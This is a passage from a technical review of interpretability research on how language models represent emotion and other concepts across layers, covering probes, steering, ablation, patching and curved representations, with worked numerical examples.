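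The first conclusion is reasonable. A likely cause is that valence and another component swapped places, as can happen when their variances are nearly equal. If two layers arrange the emotions along the same components, with variances $a_i$ at one layer and $b_i$ at the other, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \,\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If valence has variance 5 and another component has variance 4, and the two variances swap at the next layer, the CKA between the two layers is 40/41, or about 0.98.

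CKA would also stay fairly high if a new component became the first. If the existing components keep their variances of 5 and 4 and an unrelated component with variance 5.1 appears, CKA is 0.78, still above the reported minimum. The smooth change in CKA makes a swap more likely than a large new component. The published correlations with valence cover only the first component, so they can't confirm that valence is still present. Fitting a valence axis at each layer and testing it on held-out emotions would show whether it is.

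The start of the Apertus curve is odd too. With Gemma's stories, the correlation falls from 0.37 at layer 1 to 0.0895 at layer 2, then stays between 0.0894 and 0.0895 up to layer 8. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a value that constant suggests that something very large appeared at layer 2 and dominated the first component from then on. An outlier token could have this effect. The averages apparently included each story's first token, which counts for more of the average in a shorter story, so the first component might have ordered emotions by the length of their stories. This explanation is only a guess, because the researchers removed the main components of 40 neutral stories from every vector, which should have eliminated most of such an effect. Correlating the first component with story length would test it. Without that test, the Apertus curve is only weak evidence that valence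 is missing from early layers.

### One family at three sizes

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original procedure more closely, using Google's Gemma 2 27B (2024) and 205,200 new stories, and averaging only from the 50th token onwards. Averages of the model's token vectors, before any layer runs, already gave a correlation of 0.48 with human valence ratings. The correlation averaged about 0.47 over the first 22 of the 46 layers, then rose about halfway through the model, averaging about 0.69 over the next five layers and 0.735 over the eight after that. The token vectors alone therefore account for about 23 per cent of the variation in the human ratings, and those last eight layers for about 54 per cent.

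By contrast, arousal's correlation with the second component was only 0.18 for the token vectors and changed sign several times before layer 27. From then on it was stable, reaching 0.67 at layer 31. Part of the apparent instability comes from tracking only one component. At layer 26, the second component had a correlation of −0.41 with arousal, but a combination of the second and third reached 0.71. A plot of the second component would make arousal seem to appear suddenly at layer 27, although much of it was already present at layer 26. The same may be true of valence in Gemma-4-E4B.

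A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), compares six Gemma 2 models, a base and an instruction-tuned version at each of three sizes. Hollowell compared each layer's table of cosines between emotion vectors with the table from a layer two thirds of the way through the model. Hollowell considered the arrangement settled once the similarity between the tables reached 0.97 and stayed there for three layers.

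| Model size | Number of layers | Arrangement settles at layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| 9 billion | 42 | 9 (base), 10 (tuned) | 21%, 24% |
| 27 billion | 46 | 23 | 50% |

Even within one family, emotion representations settle at different depths. The early settling in the 9-billion-parameter models agrees with *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, where most layers of a model of that size matched human ratings. Size may not be the reason for the difference, since Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one but trained the largest from scratch.

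Hollowell also shows that comparing models at a single layer can be unreliable. In the smallest base model, the arousal correlation was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. That difference of 0.16 is almost as large as the rise from the smallest base model to the largest (0.17), so reading the small model one layer later removes nearly all of the apparent effect of size. Averaging over neighbouring layers would be safer.

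It is also unsettled whether positive or negative emotion appears in earlier layers. In all six models, positive emotion words became readable through the output vocabulary no later than negative ones, but *Negative Before Positive* (2026), which uses activation patching, places negative valence in earlier layers.

### Do layers go from concrete to abstract?

Many researchers describe early layers as handling individual words and later layers as handling more abstract meanings. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, January 2025) tested this description on Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. At each layer, Bogdan trained a new probe to predict a property of a very short text from the hidden state of a single word.

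| What the probe predicts | Example | Layers where it does best |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one object | "An apple": is it edible? | 2 to 7 |
| A relation between two objects | "A church and organ": are they related? | 8 to 12 |
| Whether a four-object analogy is valid | Seed is to tree as egg is to chicken | 10 to 15 |

The difficult version of the analogy test swapped the last two words, so that seed and tree were matched with chicken and egg. Each half still contained a related pair, so the probe could succeed only if the hidden state reflected a comparison of the two halves. The peaks come in the order that the concrete-to-abstract description predicts, although the gap between relations and analogies is small. This order also fits the early peak that Sun and colleagues found for the valence of isolated words.

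A further experiment separates the effect of abstraction from that of distance. Bogdan added about 100 words of unrelated filler after each text and probed the state at the last word of the filler. The probes still did better than chance, but they did best in much deeper layers. Filler placed before the text made almost no difference. Since adding filler doesn't make a relation, such as that between a church and an organ, any more abstract, a late peak may only mean that the information came from far back in the text.

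In the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, accuracy rose even less steadily. For relations and analogies, it peaked at layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33. Bogdan speculates that there may be two hierarchies, one for phrases and one for the wider context.

The distinction matters for the comparisons in Claude. The late difference at "party" could be mostly a copy of "hard" or "good" that attention brought forward, and the emotion that reappears at "her" could also be a copy. Both results could occur even if late layers were no more abstract. The overdose example is better evidence of abstraction, since "8" is not frightening in itself and the danger depends on the number, the unit and the drug together. Negation also requires combining words. A direct test would place both simple and combined meanings at two distances, just before the token being read and a hundred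 words earlier. If abstraction matters apart from distance, combined meanings should peak in later layers than simple ones at both distances.

### A shared direction in later layers

Emotion directions also seem to depend less on the type of text in deeper layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, computed directions for six emotions from several datasets, including tweets, dialogues, descriptions of events and texts written by a language model. They used the last token's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In early layers, directions for the same emotion from different datasets had low cosines, and some in Gemma pointed in opposite directions. From the middle layers onwards, they became similar.

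Directions computed from one dataset also worked on another. In Llama, the "fear" direction computed from event descriptions ranked a fearful description above another one 92 per cent of the time. The direction computed from model-written texts did so 95 per cent of the time on the same data. For surprise in dialogues, a direction from another dataset scored 77 per cent, while the one computed from the dialogues themselves scored 70.5 per cent. Each figure is for the best layer, so all are slightly optimistic. The results are good evidence that the directions pick up something common to quite different kinds of text.

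However, that common element might be the model's answer, because the prompts in this test asked the model to infer the emotion and it produces its answer from the last token. In another experiment in the same paper, a probe on Llama's last token was at most 57 per cent accurate for tweets without any instruction, and its accuracy declined after the early layers. When the prompt asked for the emotion, accuracy rose to 81 per cent in the late layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar use this effect to explain why earlier studies disagreed about the depth at which models represent emotion. Comparing trajectories from two studies therefore requires checking what the prompts asked the model to do.

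### Arousal before valence

A small experiment on Qwen3-8B found that arousal becomes readable at an earlier layer than valence. In *Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, Camporese trained probes on the last token of 120 prompts. The arousal probe was 98 to 99 per cent accurate by layer 8, while the valence probe levelled off at about 95 per cent around layer 12. Camporese warns that the order may come from the prompts, and with so few of them, a consistent difference in wording or punctuation could produce it.

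In Gemma 2 27B, arousal appeared in later layers than valence. The two results could both be true, because a probe trained on arousal labels can use a direction along which the states vary only slightly, while arousal becomes a leading component only if it accounts for much of the variation among emotions. The studies also differed in that one read last tokens and the other averaged over stories. Running both methods on the same model and texts would show whether the results really disagree.

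### What the same measurements would need for social complexity

None of these studies measured social complexity. Each design could be adapted, but the requirements differ:

| Finding | Measured on | What a version for social complexity would need |
|---|---|---|
| Context changes positions in later layers (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Single tokens | Pairs of texts in which one word changes who knows what |
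| The depth at which valence appears differs between models (*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* and Hollowell) | Averages over stories | Many situations with human ratings for each facet, and an axis fitted to the ratings at every layer |
| Objects peak before relations and analogies (Bogdan) | Single words | Separate probes for number of people, relations and nested beliefs, with and without filler |
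| Directions from different datasets converge (Maheswaran and Desarkar) | Last tokens | Axes from fiction, news and dialogue, and prompts that ask nothing about the people |
| Arousal is readable before valence (Camporese) | Last tokens | One probe per facet, on texts with matched wording and punctuation |

The third row leads to the prediction that, if the concrete-to-abstract description holds, the number of people should be readable in earlier layers than the relations between them, and nested beliefs should become readable last. An axis that combined them would then measure mostly the number of people in early layers and mostly beliefs in late ones, so its curve could rise or fall only because the mixture changed.

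For the first row, the changed word should have no social meaning of its own, like the digit in the overdose prompt. One possible pair is "Ben left the room before Ana moved his keys" and the same sentence with "after" in place of "before". Ben probably has a false belief about where his keys are in the first version, but may well have seen Ana move them in the second. Both versions can continue with the same sentence about dinner, which lets the researcher check whether late layers carry the difference forward.

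A second pair, "Ben left the room before the clock struck ten" and the same sentence with "after", controls for the changed word. People should first confirm that they find the false-belief version more complex. The measurement at each layer is then the difference between the two versions' readings on the axis at "keys", minus the same difference at "ten". If the axis responds to what each character knows, the result should be near zero in early layers and grow in later ones. If the two differences are equal at every layer, the axis is responding only to the change from "before" to "after".

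## Does the model use the direction along which a concept can be read?

A concept can be easy to read from hidden states even if nothing in the model's output depends on it. To test this, researchers change the hidden states along the axis during a run and observe the output. Changes along valence and emotion axes do alter what models choose and write. However, the layer where a concept is easiest to read is often not the layer where changing it has the most effect. Changing hidden states along a direction can also alter the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

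### Readable but unused

The last layer is the simplest example. A model predicts the next token from the final hidden state of the last token alone, so in a prompt of 200 tokens, the other 199 final states have no effect on that prediction. A probe may still recover valence from every one of them, and they make up almost all of an average over the prompt.

Attention can copy information from an earlier token's hidden state to the last token, but the original stays in the residual stream. Suppose layer 12 copies the valence of "wonderful" to the last token, and no later layer attends to "wonderful" again. Valence may remain readable at "wonderful" up to layer 32, and may even become easier to read, but changing it there after layer 12 would not affect the generated text. Srivastav (2026) points out in *Steering the Language Axis* that a successful probe shows that information is present,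 but doesn't establish that the model uses it to generate text.

### Steering, ablation and patching

In steering, researchers add a multiple $\alpha$ of the axis's unit vector $u$ to the hidden state $h$. In ablation, they remove the state's component along the axis, measured from an average state $\mu$, so that every text has the same average position on that axis. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts and copy a hidden state $h^*$ from one run into the other. They normally replace the whole state, but they can also copy only its position along an axis. The table applies each operation to the toy state (2, 1) with the axis (0.6, 0.8), taking $\mu$ as zero and $h^*$ as (4, 2).

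| Intervention | New hidden state | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, $\alpha = 3$ | $h + \alpha u$ | (3.8, 3.4) | Is a change along the axis enough to alter the output? |
| Ablation | $h - \left(u\cdot(h-\mu)\right)u$ | (0.8, −0.6) | Does the output depend on the position along the axis? |
| Patching | $h^*$ | (4, 2) | At which layers and tokens does the difference between two runs affect the output? |
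| Patching along the axis | $h + \left(u\cdot(h^*-h)\right)u$ | (3.2, 2.6) | How much of that effect depends on the axis? |

If the two unmodified runs have output scores $S$ and $S^*$, the share of the difference that a patch reproduces is

$$\frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S}{S^* - S}$$

Some researchers leave $\mu$ out of ablation and set the position along the direction to zero. When all hidden states share a large common vector, zero may lie far outside the normal range of positions, and this alone may make the output worse. A large enough change in any direction disturbs a model, so steering and ablation also need a comparison with random directions.

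### Steering preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion vectors influence what Claude Sonnet 4.5 says it prefers. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between the activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They used these choices to compute an Elo score for each activity. They then asked the model about each activity separately and measured where its hidden states at the activity's tokens fell along each emotion vector. Positions along the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and positions along the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

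The researchers had so far only read the hidden states. They then added an emotion vector at the tokens of half the activities, left the other half alone and repeated the choices. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would rise to 77 per cent with the first change and fall to 15 per cent with the second. The opposite signs show that the model was not simply reacting to disturbance. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted preferences beforehand.

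To see what this figure means, let $c$ be the covariance between the hidden states and the Elo scores, and let $g$ be the direction to which the model's choice is most sensitive. For small changes, and apart from scaling, an emotion vector $v_e$ then has

$$\text{association with preference} = c\cdot v_e, \qquad \text{effect of steering} = g\cdot v_e$$

The correlation of 0.85 suggests that $c$ and $g$ rank the emotion vectors in much the same way, which would mean that the differences that accompany preferences are similar to those that produce them. But most emotion vectors have a large valence component, so agreement on valence alone could give a high correlation. The result doesn't show that "blissful" has any effect beyond that of being positive.

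The steering was also strong. Sofroniew and colleagues added vectors half as long as an average hidden state, while the readings they list for individual activities on the "blissful" vector are mostly between 0 and 0.04. If these readings are cosines, like others in the paper, the added amount was more than ten times as large as most of them, and the experiment shows how the model responds to states far more "blissful" than any the activities produced.

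The vectors also don't seem to insert content from the stories used to build them. When the researchers steered the model and asked what had just happened, it still answered that the conversation had only begun, and did not invent events from the stories.

### Effects on other scales

Steering one emotion often affects related ones. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model how it felt, steering with the "loving" vector also made "happy", "proud" and "inspired" more likely. Kozlowski and Boutyline measured this spillover for their 32 rating scales. For example, they asked the model whether it associated "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", steered the word along a different axis, such as beautiful to ugly, and recorded how the answer changed.

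They changed the hidden states only at the tokens of the word itself, so the intervention could affect the answer only if attention carried its effect to the last token. If $w$ is the word's hidden state and $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors along the two axes, steering along $a$ changes the position on $b$ to

$$b\cdot\left(w + \alpha\lVert w\rVert a\right) = b\cdot w + \alpha\lVert w\rVert\,(a\cdot b)$$

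The researchers used $\alpha = 0.33$, so when two axes have a cosine of 0.3, steering along one moves the state's position on the other by about a tenth of the state's length. That shift follows from geometry, but the model's answers also changed accordingly, with larger spillover between axes that had larger cosines. Spillover was weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so were the effects on the steered scale, which suggests that the larger model is harder to steer in general.

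The result supports the view that the model's answers depend on directions close to these axes. But the axes may all partly measure how good something is, which could explain most of the result and of the moderate correlations with human ratings. Steering "piano" towards "beautiful" may make the model's answers about it more favourable in general, and so also rate it as softer, wiser and more honest.

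### Hidden valence behind identical text

Steering usually changes the words a model writes, and the model may then respond to its own words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment that rules this out. They computed a valence axis as a difference of means between passages about positive states, such as relief, and negative ones, such as dread, and removed the main components of neutral text. The experiment then had four steps:

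1. The model describes two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each, without steering.
2. The researchers run the same text through the model again and steer only at the tokens about one zone.
3. They switch steering off and ask which zone the model wants to continue in.
4. They compare the answer with the one from a run without any steering.

The two runs have identical visible text and differ only in their keys and values, the vectors that a model stores for earlier tokens so that later ones can attend to them. OLMo-2-32B favoured the steered zone under positive steering and avoided it under negative steering, in proportion to the steering strength. In one session, positive steering multiplied the odds of choosing the zone by nearly six.

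Berg and Kaiser repeated the test with 24 random directions of the same length, whose effects were much smaller and centred near zero. They also built axes for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow. In the five models with a robust valence effect, these axes influenced the choice less than valence did. The valence effect was not robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown one, so steering didn't merely make the zone's name more likely.

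The same paper contains the best evidence that a readable direction can go unused. Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo from different stages of training. The valence axes of the base model and the finished model had a cosine of 0.995, yet the base model's choices hardly depended on hidden valence. The dependence appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. A reading along the axis would have been possible throughout. (The base model also made little use of valence in the visible descriptions, so it may simply not have treated the question as a choice.)

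Even a clean result like this doesn't show what the direction represents. Steering changed the model's choice by about the same amount when the text described visits by a person called Maya instead of the model's own. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steered state mainly becomes a property of the zone, available to anyone making the choice, rather than a record of how the model felt there.

### Is the peak of a trajectory a good place to intervene?

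For each layer, Srivastav computed a language axis, the principal component that best separates texts in different languages, such as English and Chinese. Steering along this axis can control the model's output. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, it raised the share of Chinese characters in replies to English prompts to 0.994, while a random change of the same size gave 0.027.

However, the success of steering depended heavily on which language it started from. Steering from English to Chinese worked mainly in layers 17 to 23, whereas steering from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range. When Srivastav steered the larger Qwen 3.5-9B towards English, 83 per cent of outputs changed language without becoming repetitive, compared with 7 per cent towards Chinese. An axis separates two groups equally well whichever group one starts from, so a curve of readability cannot predict both results.

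When Srivastav ablated the language component at early or middle layers during replies to Chinese prompts, the share of Chinese characters stayed near its normal 0.890. Only ablation at the last layer reduced it sharply, to 0.176. Steering showed that the direction was sufficient to change the language, but ablation at most layers showed that it was not necessary. Later layers may have restored the missing information from other tokens or directions, so an ablation without effect doesn't prove that the model ignores an axis.

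*Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026) compares removing a concept at the layer where it separates best with removing it at the layer where its direction has settled, using 17 concepts in 26 models. Removal at the settled layer reduced the separation more in 304 of the 442 combinations (68.8 per cent), but in only 44.1 per cent of cases in Gemma models. For negation in GPT-2 XL, removal at the layer of best separation left 59 per cent of the original separation, and removal one layer later left 31 per cent.

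These figures support the claim that the peak is often not the best place to remove a concept, but they are weaker evidence that settling is the reason. Later layers can write the concept back into the residual stream, so a later removal leaves fewer layers that can restore it. Henry also found that removal at the peak was 3.59 times as strong as removal just outside it, so being later can't be the whole explanation unless those outside layers came before the peak.

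The reported damage is a loss of separation between hidden states, not a change in what the model writes. This also makes it less impressive that removing the direction at the peak had 606.6 times the effect of removing a random one. In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, removing a random direction shortens the gap between two groups by about 0.03 per cent on average, and removing almost any direction along which the groups differ would shorten it far more.

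*Negative Before Positive* used patching to look for the depth at which good and bad news affect a model's output. It compared sentences such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" with versions that said "rejected" and neutral versions about receiving an email. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the study replaced the neutral run's hidden states with those from the good or bad version, one layer at a time. It scored the output by the average log probability of words like "congratulations" minus that of words like "okay" and "sorry". Patching had its largest effect at 14 to 27 per cent of the model's depth for bad news and 53 to 66 per cent for good news.

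There are several reasons to doubt this order:

- The description of the procedure does not specify which tokens were patched. Replacing the states of all tokens gives the later layers exactly what they received in the other run, so every layer would have the same effect and the peak would reflect rounding errors.
- Bad news lowers the score. If the "maximum" effect means the highest signed value, the procedure picks the layer where bad news had the least effect. (The paper elsewhere refers to the effect's magnitude, which would avoid this problem.)
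- Of the six words on the negative side of the score, only "sorry" is clearly negative, so the score mostly distinguishes warm replies from flat ones.
- The good-news direction steered 92 to 100 per cent of neutral prompts towards positive words, but the bad-news direction had a weak effect in the Qwen models and the reverse of the expected one in Llama.

The steering result is reasonable evidence that these models respond to a good-news direction. The claim about depth needs a replication that patches specified tokens. Even if the claim holds, the explanation may simply be that words like "rejected" are easier to recognise without context, as the paper acknowledges.

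The peak of a trajectory is only a starting point for finding where to intervene. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their readings about two thirds of the way through the model, but steered preferences in the middle layers because their tests had shown that those layers mattered for the choice. The safest approach is to try many layers, again with separate texts for choosing and testing. When steering near the end of a model gives high control, the quality of the text should also be checked. In Srivastav's experiments, sufficiently strong steering in late layers always made the output repetitive or otherwise worse, typically starting about three quarters of the way through the model.

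### Good detectors can be poor steering vectors

The choice of axis also depends on whether one wants to read a concept or steer the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues showed this in *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark with 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. They scored detection from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as chance. For steering, another model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three.

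| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe and the difference of means were equally good at detection, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. Sparse autoencoder directions were much worse than the probe at detection but better at steering.

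The earlier toy example, where the classifier's axis pointed along (5, −4) to correct for formality, suggests why. Steering along this axis far enough to cover the horizontal gap of 4 units between the groups means adding (4, −3.2). Because of the correction, a state that starts at the centre of the negative group ends up about 2.4 standard deviations from the centre of the positive group, whereas adding the difference of means would take it exactly there.

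### One direction for four tasks

Hewitt raises a more basic objection to interpreting steering results. In experiments published in November 2026, he trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third one.

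The structure of these networks can explain both results. Normalisation rescales the state before each block, so a stronger push changes the direction of the block's input. For example, adding (0, 1) to the state (10, 0) at strengths of 2, 10 and 50 turns it by 11, 45 and 79 degrees from its original direction. A network can respond to these three inputs in unrelated ways. Similarly, a unit that becomes active only when two inputs are both large can respond to the sum of two vectors but to neither vector alone.

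So success at one strength doesn't show that a direction stands for a concept. A better test covers a range of positive and negative strengths, as Berg and Kaiser's did, and checks that the effect grows steadily. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but argues that researchers should not rely on this being so.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, because he obtained them by optimising the output, and an optimiser can find odd solutions that the model would never produce by itself. Hewitt sees no reason to consider a difference of means more natural, since averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and he notes that optimised vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He asks anyone who finds the distinction important to define "natural" in a way that excludes his counterexamples. He also grants some merit to the intuitions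 in a 2026 essay by Africa for why differences of means should work.

There is a good case for the difference of means, though it concerns evidence more than performance. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The first is +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. The second is 0 for all texts, but it is the only one that affects the output. The axis (0.71, 0.71) separates the texts perfectly, and all three kinds of intervention appear to confirm that the model uses it:

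- Steering along the axis changes the second coordinate, and so the output.
- Ablation turns the positive state (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which also changes the output.
- Patching the position of a positive text into a negative one turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), with the same consequence.

But the model never uses valence in this example, because the second coordinate is the same for every normal text. The difference of means is (2, 0), which points only along the first coordinate. Intervening along it would have no effect, which correctly reflects that the model doesn't use valence. An optimised vector would point along the second coordinate, because changing that coordinate changes the output.

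This suggests that a natural vector should contain only differences that actually occur between texts, which would partly answer Hewitt's challenge. His counterexamples did not have to meet this condition, so they don't show whether a vector that met it could also steer four tasks. The condition is not enough, because a difference of means can still contain confounds and noise, and too large a multiple of it is also unnatural.

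Hewitt is probably right about performance. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, ReFT-r1 steered much better than the difference of means, although another trained vector scored only 0.026. In one of Srivastav's comparisons with changes of equal size, a principal component switched English to Chinese in 24.5 per cent of cases and a difference of means in 11.2 per cent. But a vector trained to change the output will have some effect if training succeeded. A difference of means is computed from hidden states alone, so the prediction that it would affect the output could have failed.

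### What a successful intervention proves

A successful steering experiment shows that the later layers respond to a direction at the strength and in the context tested. To conclude that the model uses the direction in normal operation, we also need evidence that hidden states vary along it between ordinary texts, that changes of natural size affect the output, and that the output depends on those changes at the layers and tokens in question.

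Berg and Kaiser's experiment comes closest to ordinary text in the size of the change it makes to the hidden state. In three models, they weakened the steering to one thirty-second of full strength and could still detect the effect. In OLMo that is about 1 per cent of a typical hidden state's length, so it is hard to dismiss the result as a reaction to an extreme state. But they steered every token about the zone on six occasions, and ordinary text may not shift valence so uniformly.

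A more direct test takes two ordinary texts that lead to different outputs and patches only the position along a difference-of-means axis from one into the other. Suppose the output score is 0.2 for the first text and 1.2 for the second, and patching the second text's position into the first raises the score to 0.9. The patch then reproduces 70 per cent of the difference. If patching along random directions reproduces almost none of it, that is good evidence that the model normally uses the axis, or something that varies with it, at that layer. If steering works well but the patch reproduces only 5 per cent, the model can respond to the direction but probably gets most of its information about the concept from elsewhere.

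## What can a trajectory not show about the computation?

Suppose that the average position of positive texts on a valence axis rises between layers 10 and 20. The rise alone does not show that the model computes the valence of a text in those layers. That conclusion depends on several premises, any of which can be false without changing the trajectory.

| Premise | How it can be false |
|---|---|
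| The axis measures valence. | It measures something that varies with valence. |
| Layers 10 to 20 moved the states along the axis. | The researcher refitted the axis at each layer, and the axis turned. |
| The climb is larger than unrelated updates would produce. | Many small updates added up by chance. |
| These layers worked out the valence. | They copied it from another token. |
| Valence was not available before layer 10. | Earlier states contained it in a form that the axis misses. |
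| Later layers use it. | No later component reads it. |

Matched controls can test whether an axis measures the concept it is labelled with. Using the same axis at every layer ensures that changes in the trajectory don't come from the axis turning between layers. Patching tests whether later layers use the result. We need other kinds of evidence to tell whether the model copied the information rather than computing it, whether the hidden state contains information the axis misses, and whether small contributions added up along the axis by chance.

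### Looking up, copying and spreading

A trajectory can show that a layer raised a token's position by 2 units, but not how. The layer's MLP block may respond to the word "wonderful" by adding a stored vector. One of its attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) may copy a vector from an earlier token, where a previous layer had computed the valence. Or one component may add 5 while another subtracts 3. Measuring more directions may not distinguish the first two cases, since the MLP block and the attention head could add exactly the same vector.

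A trajectory may not show where a model got its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an example from Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a sum and told the model to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but Anthropic's researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model still answered 491. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, showed that the model had calculated the answer while reading the question. When it replied, it drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own. If the tool had returned 491, a curve for that number would have looked the same whether the model took it from the tool or from its own calculation.

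Copying can also make an averaged curve rise when the model computes nothing new. If one of ten tokens is at 10 on the concept axis and the rest are at 0, the average is 1. If attention then copies the signal at half strength to four later tokens, each of those moves to 5 and the average rises to 3.

Averaging over a prompt also mixes tokens that affect the answer at different layers. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 144 prompts asking which month comes a certain number of months after another. Changing the hidden state at the starting month altered the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while changing it at the last token did so mainly in the last third. So most of the states in an average over the prompt may stop affecting the answer well before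 the last layer.

### Information that lies off the axis

A flat curve is also weak evidence that information is absent. Suppose the hidden state of a short phrase has two coordinates. The first is +1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative one, and the second is −1 if the phrase contains a negation and +1 otherwise.

| Phrase | Hidden state | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | positive |
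| not bad | (−1, −1) | positive |
| not good | (1, −1) | negative |
| bad | (−1, 1) | negative |

The positive phrases average (0, 0), and so do the negative ones, so the difference of means is zero. No other axis separates the two groups either. When projected onto any line through the origin, the two positive states lie at opposite positions, as do the two negative states, so a single threshold can sort at most three of the four phrases correctly. The product of the two coordinates, however, classifies all four correctly.

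An MLP block can make this information linearly readable. For a state (x, y), two units can compute |x + y|, which is 2 for both positive phrases and 0 for both negative ones, and write the result into a third coordinate. An axis refitted after that layer separates the phrases perfectly. The jump in the curve marks the layer where valence became linearly readable, although the earlier states already determined it. The late separation of negated from plain emotion statements in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have arisen this way.

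In real data, sampling noise would still give the difference of means some direction, but testing it on held-out texts would show that the direction is only noise. A more flexible probe could find the product, but the probe might be doing a calculation that the model never does.

### Circles and curved surfaces

Some concepts need more than one axis because their values form a loop. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, an axis from the centre through Monday puts Monday at 1, Tuesday and Sunday at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. The days in each pair share a position because they are equally far from Monday in opposite directions. A second axis at right angles to the first would separate them.

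Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19. Days formed a cycle, ages and temperatures formed curved lines, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When the researchers moved a state gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the output probabilities changed smoothly. This shows that later layers respond to such changes, but not that they rely on the curve, because a short step between neighbours is nearly straight. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives better evidence that they do. In the same model, distances along the curve between weekdays or months matched the distances between the corresponding output distributions more closely than straight-line distances did.

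*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) shows how a straight axis can mislead when hidden states lie along a curve. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the bell curve in both mean and spread. The hidden states for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curved line. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked worse and worse on pairs of means further away, so an axis fitted at one end of the range was a poor measure at the other. Moving along a straight axis also changed more than the mean. When the researchers pushed states straight from 300 towards 700, the predicted mean reached 500 but the predicted spread became much too large. Following the curved line largely avoided this.

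Sarfati and colleagues report that the number of dimensions their probes span rises with depth and drops at the last layer, but at least part of this trend over layers came from how the probes were trained. When another researcher repeated the analysis with a different optimisation algorithm, the number was low at every layer and the drop disappeared.

Valence seems to be only slightly curved. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* reports a V-shaped map of emotions with neutral at the point, but the method would tend to produce a V even if the hidden states lay on a straight line, a distortion statisticians call the horseshoe effect. The method uses classifier accuracy, which runs from about 0.5 to 1, as the distance between emotions. Suppose a classifier tells neutral from joy and from sadness with accuracy 0.9, and joy from sadness with accuracy 1. These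 three distances don't fit on a straight line, because 0.9 + 0.9 is much more than 1. A two-dimensional map must therefore put neutral about 0.75 away from the line between joy and sadness.

The researchers also used a separability index that should not have this ceiling. They compared ordinary scaling with Isomap, which measures distance in short hops between neighbours and so follows a curve. When they reduced the emotions to a single dimension, Isomap scored higher at preserving neighbourhoods, by 0.16 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.13 in Mistral 7B on a scale from 0 to 1. With more dimensions, the two methods differed by less than 0.03. They reasonably conclude that there is some curvature but straight-line methods remain adequate.

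Sun and colleagues report that their emotion vectors form a circle, rather than a V, when projected onto valence and arousal axes. But they fitted those axes to ratings of the same emotions, so a circle in the ratings would also appear in the plot.

### Smooth paths need no special cause

Curves also appear when researchers plot one text's states, or one concept's vectors, from layer to layer. Here a regular shape is weak evidence of anything, because each layer adds to a running sum. The simplest running sum is a random walk, which adds an independent random step each time:

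$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

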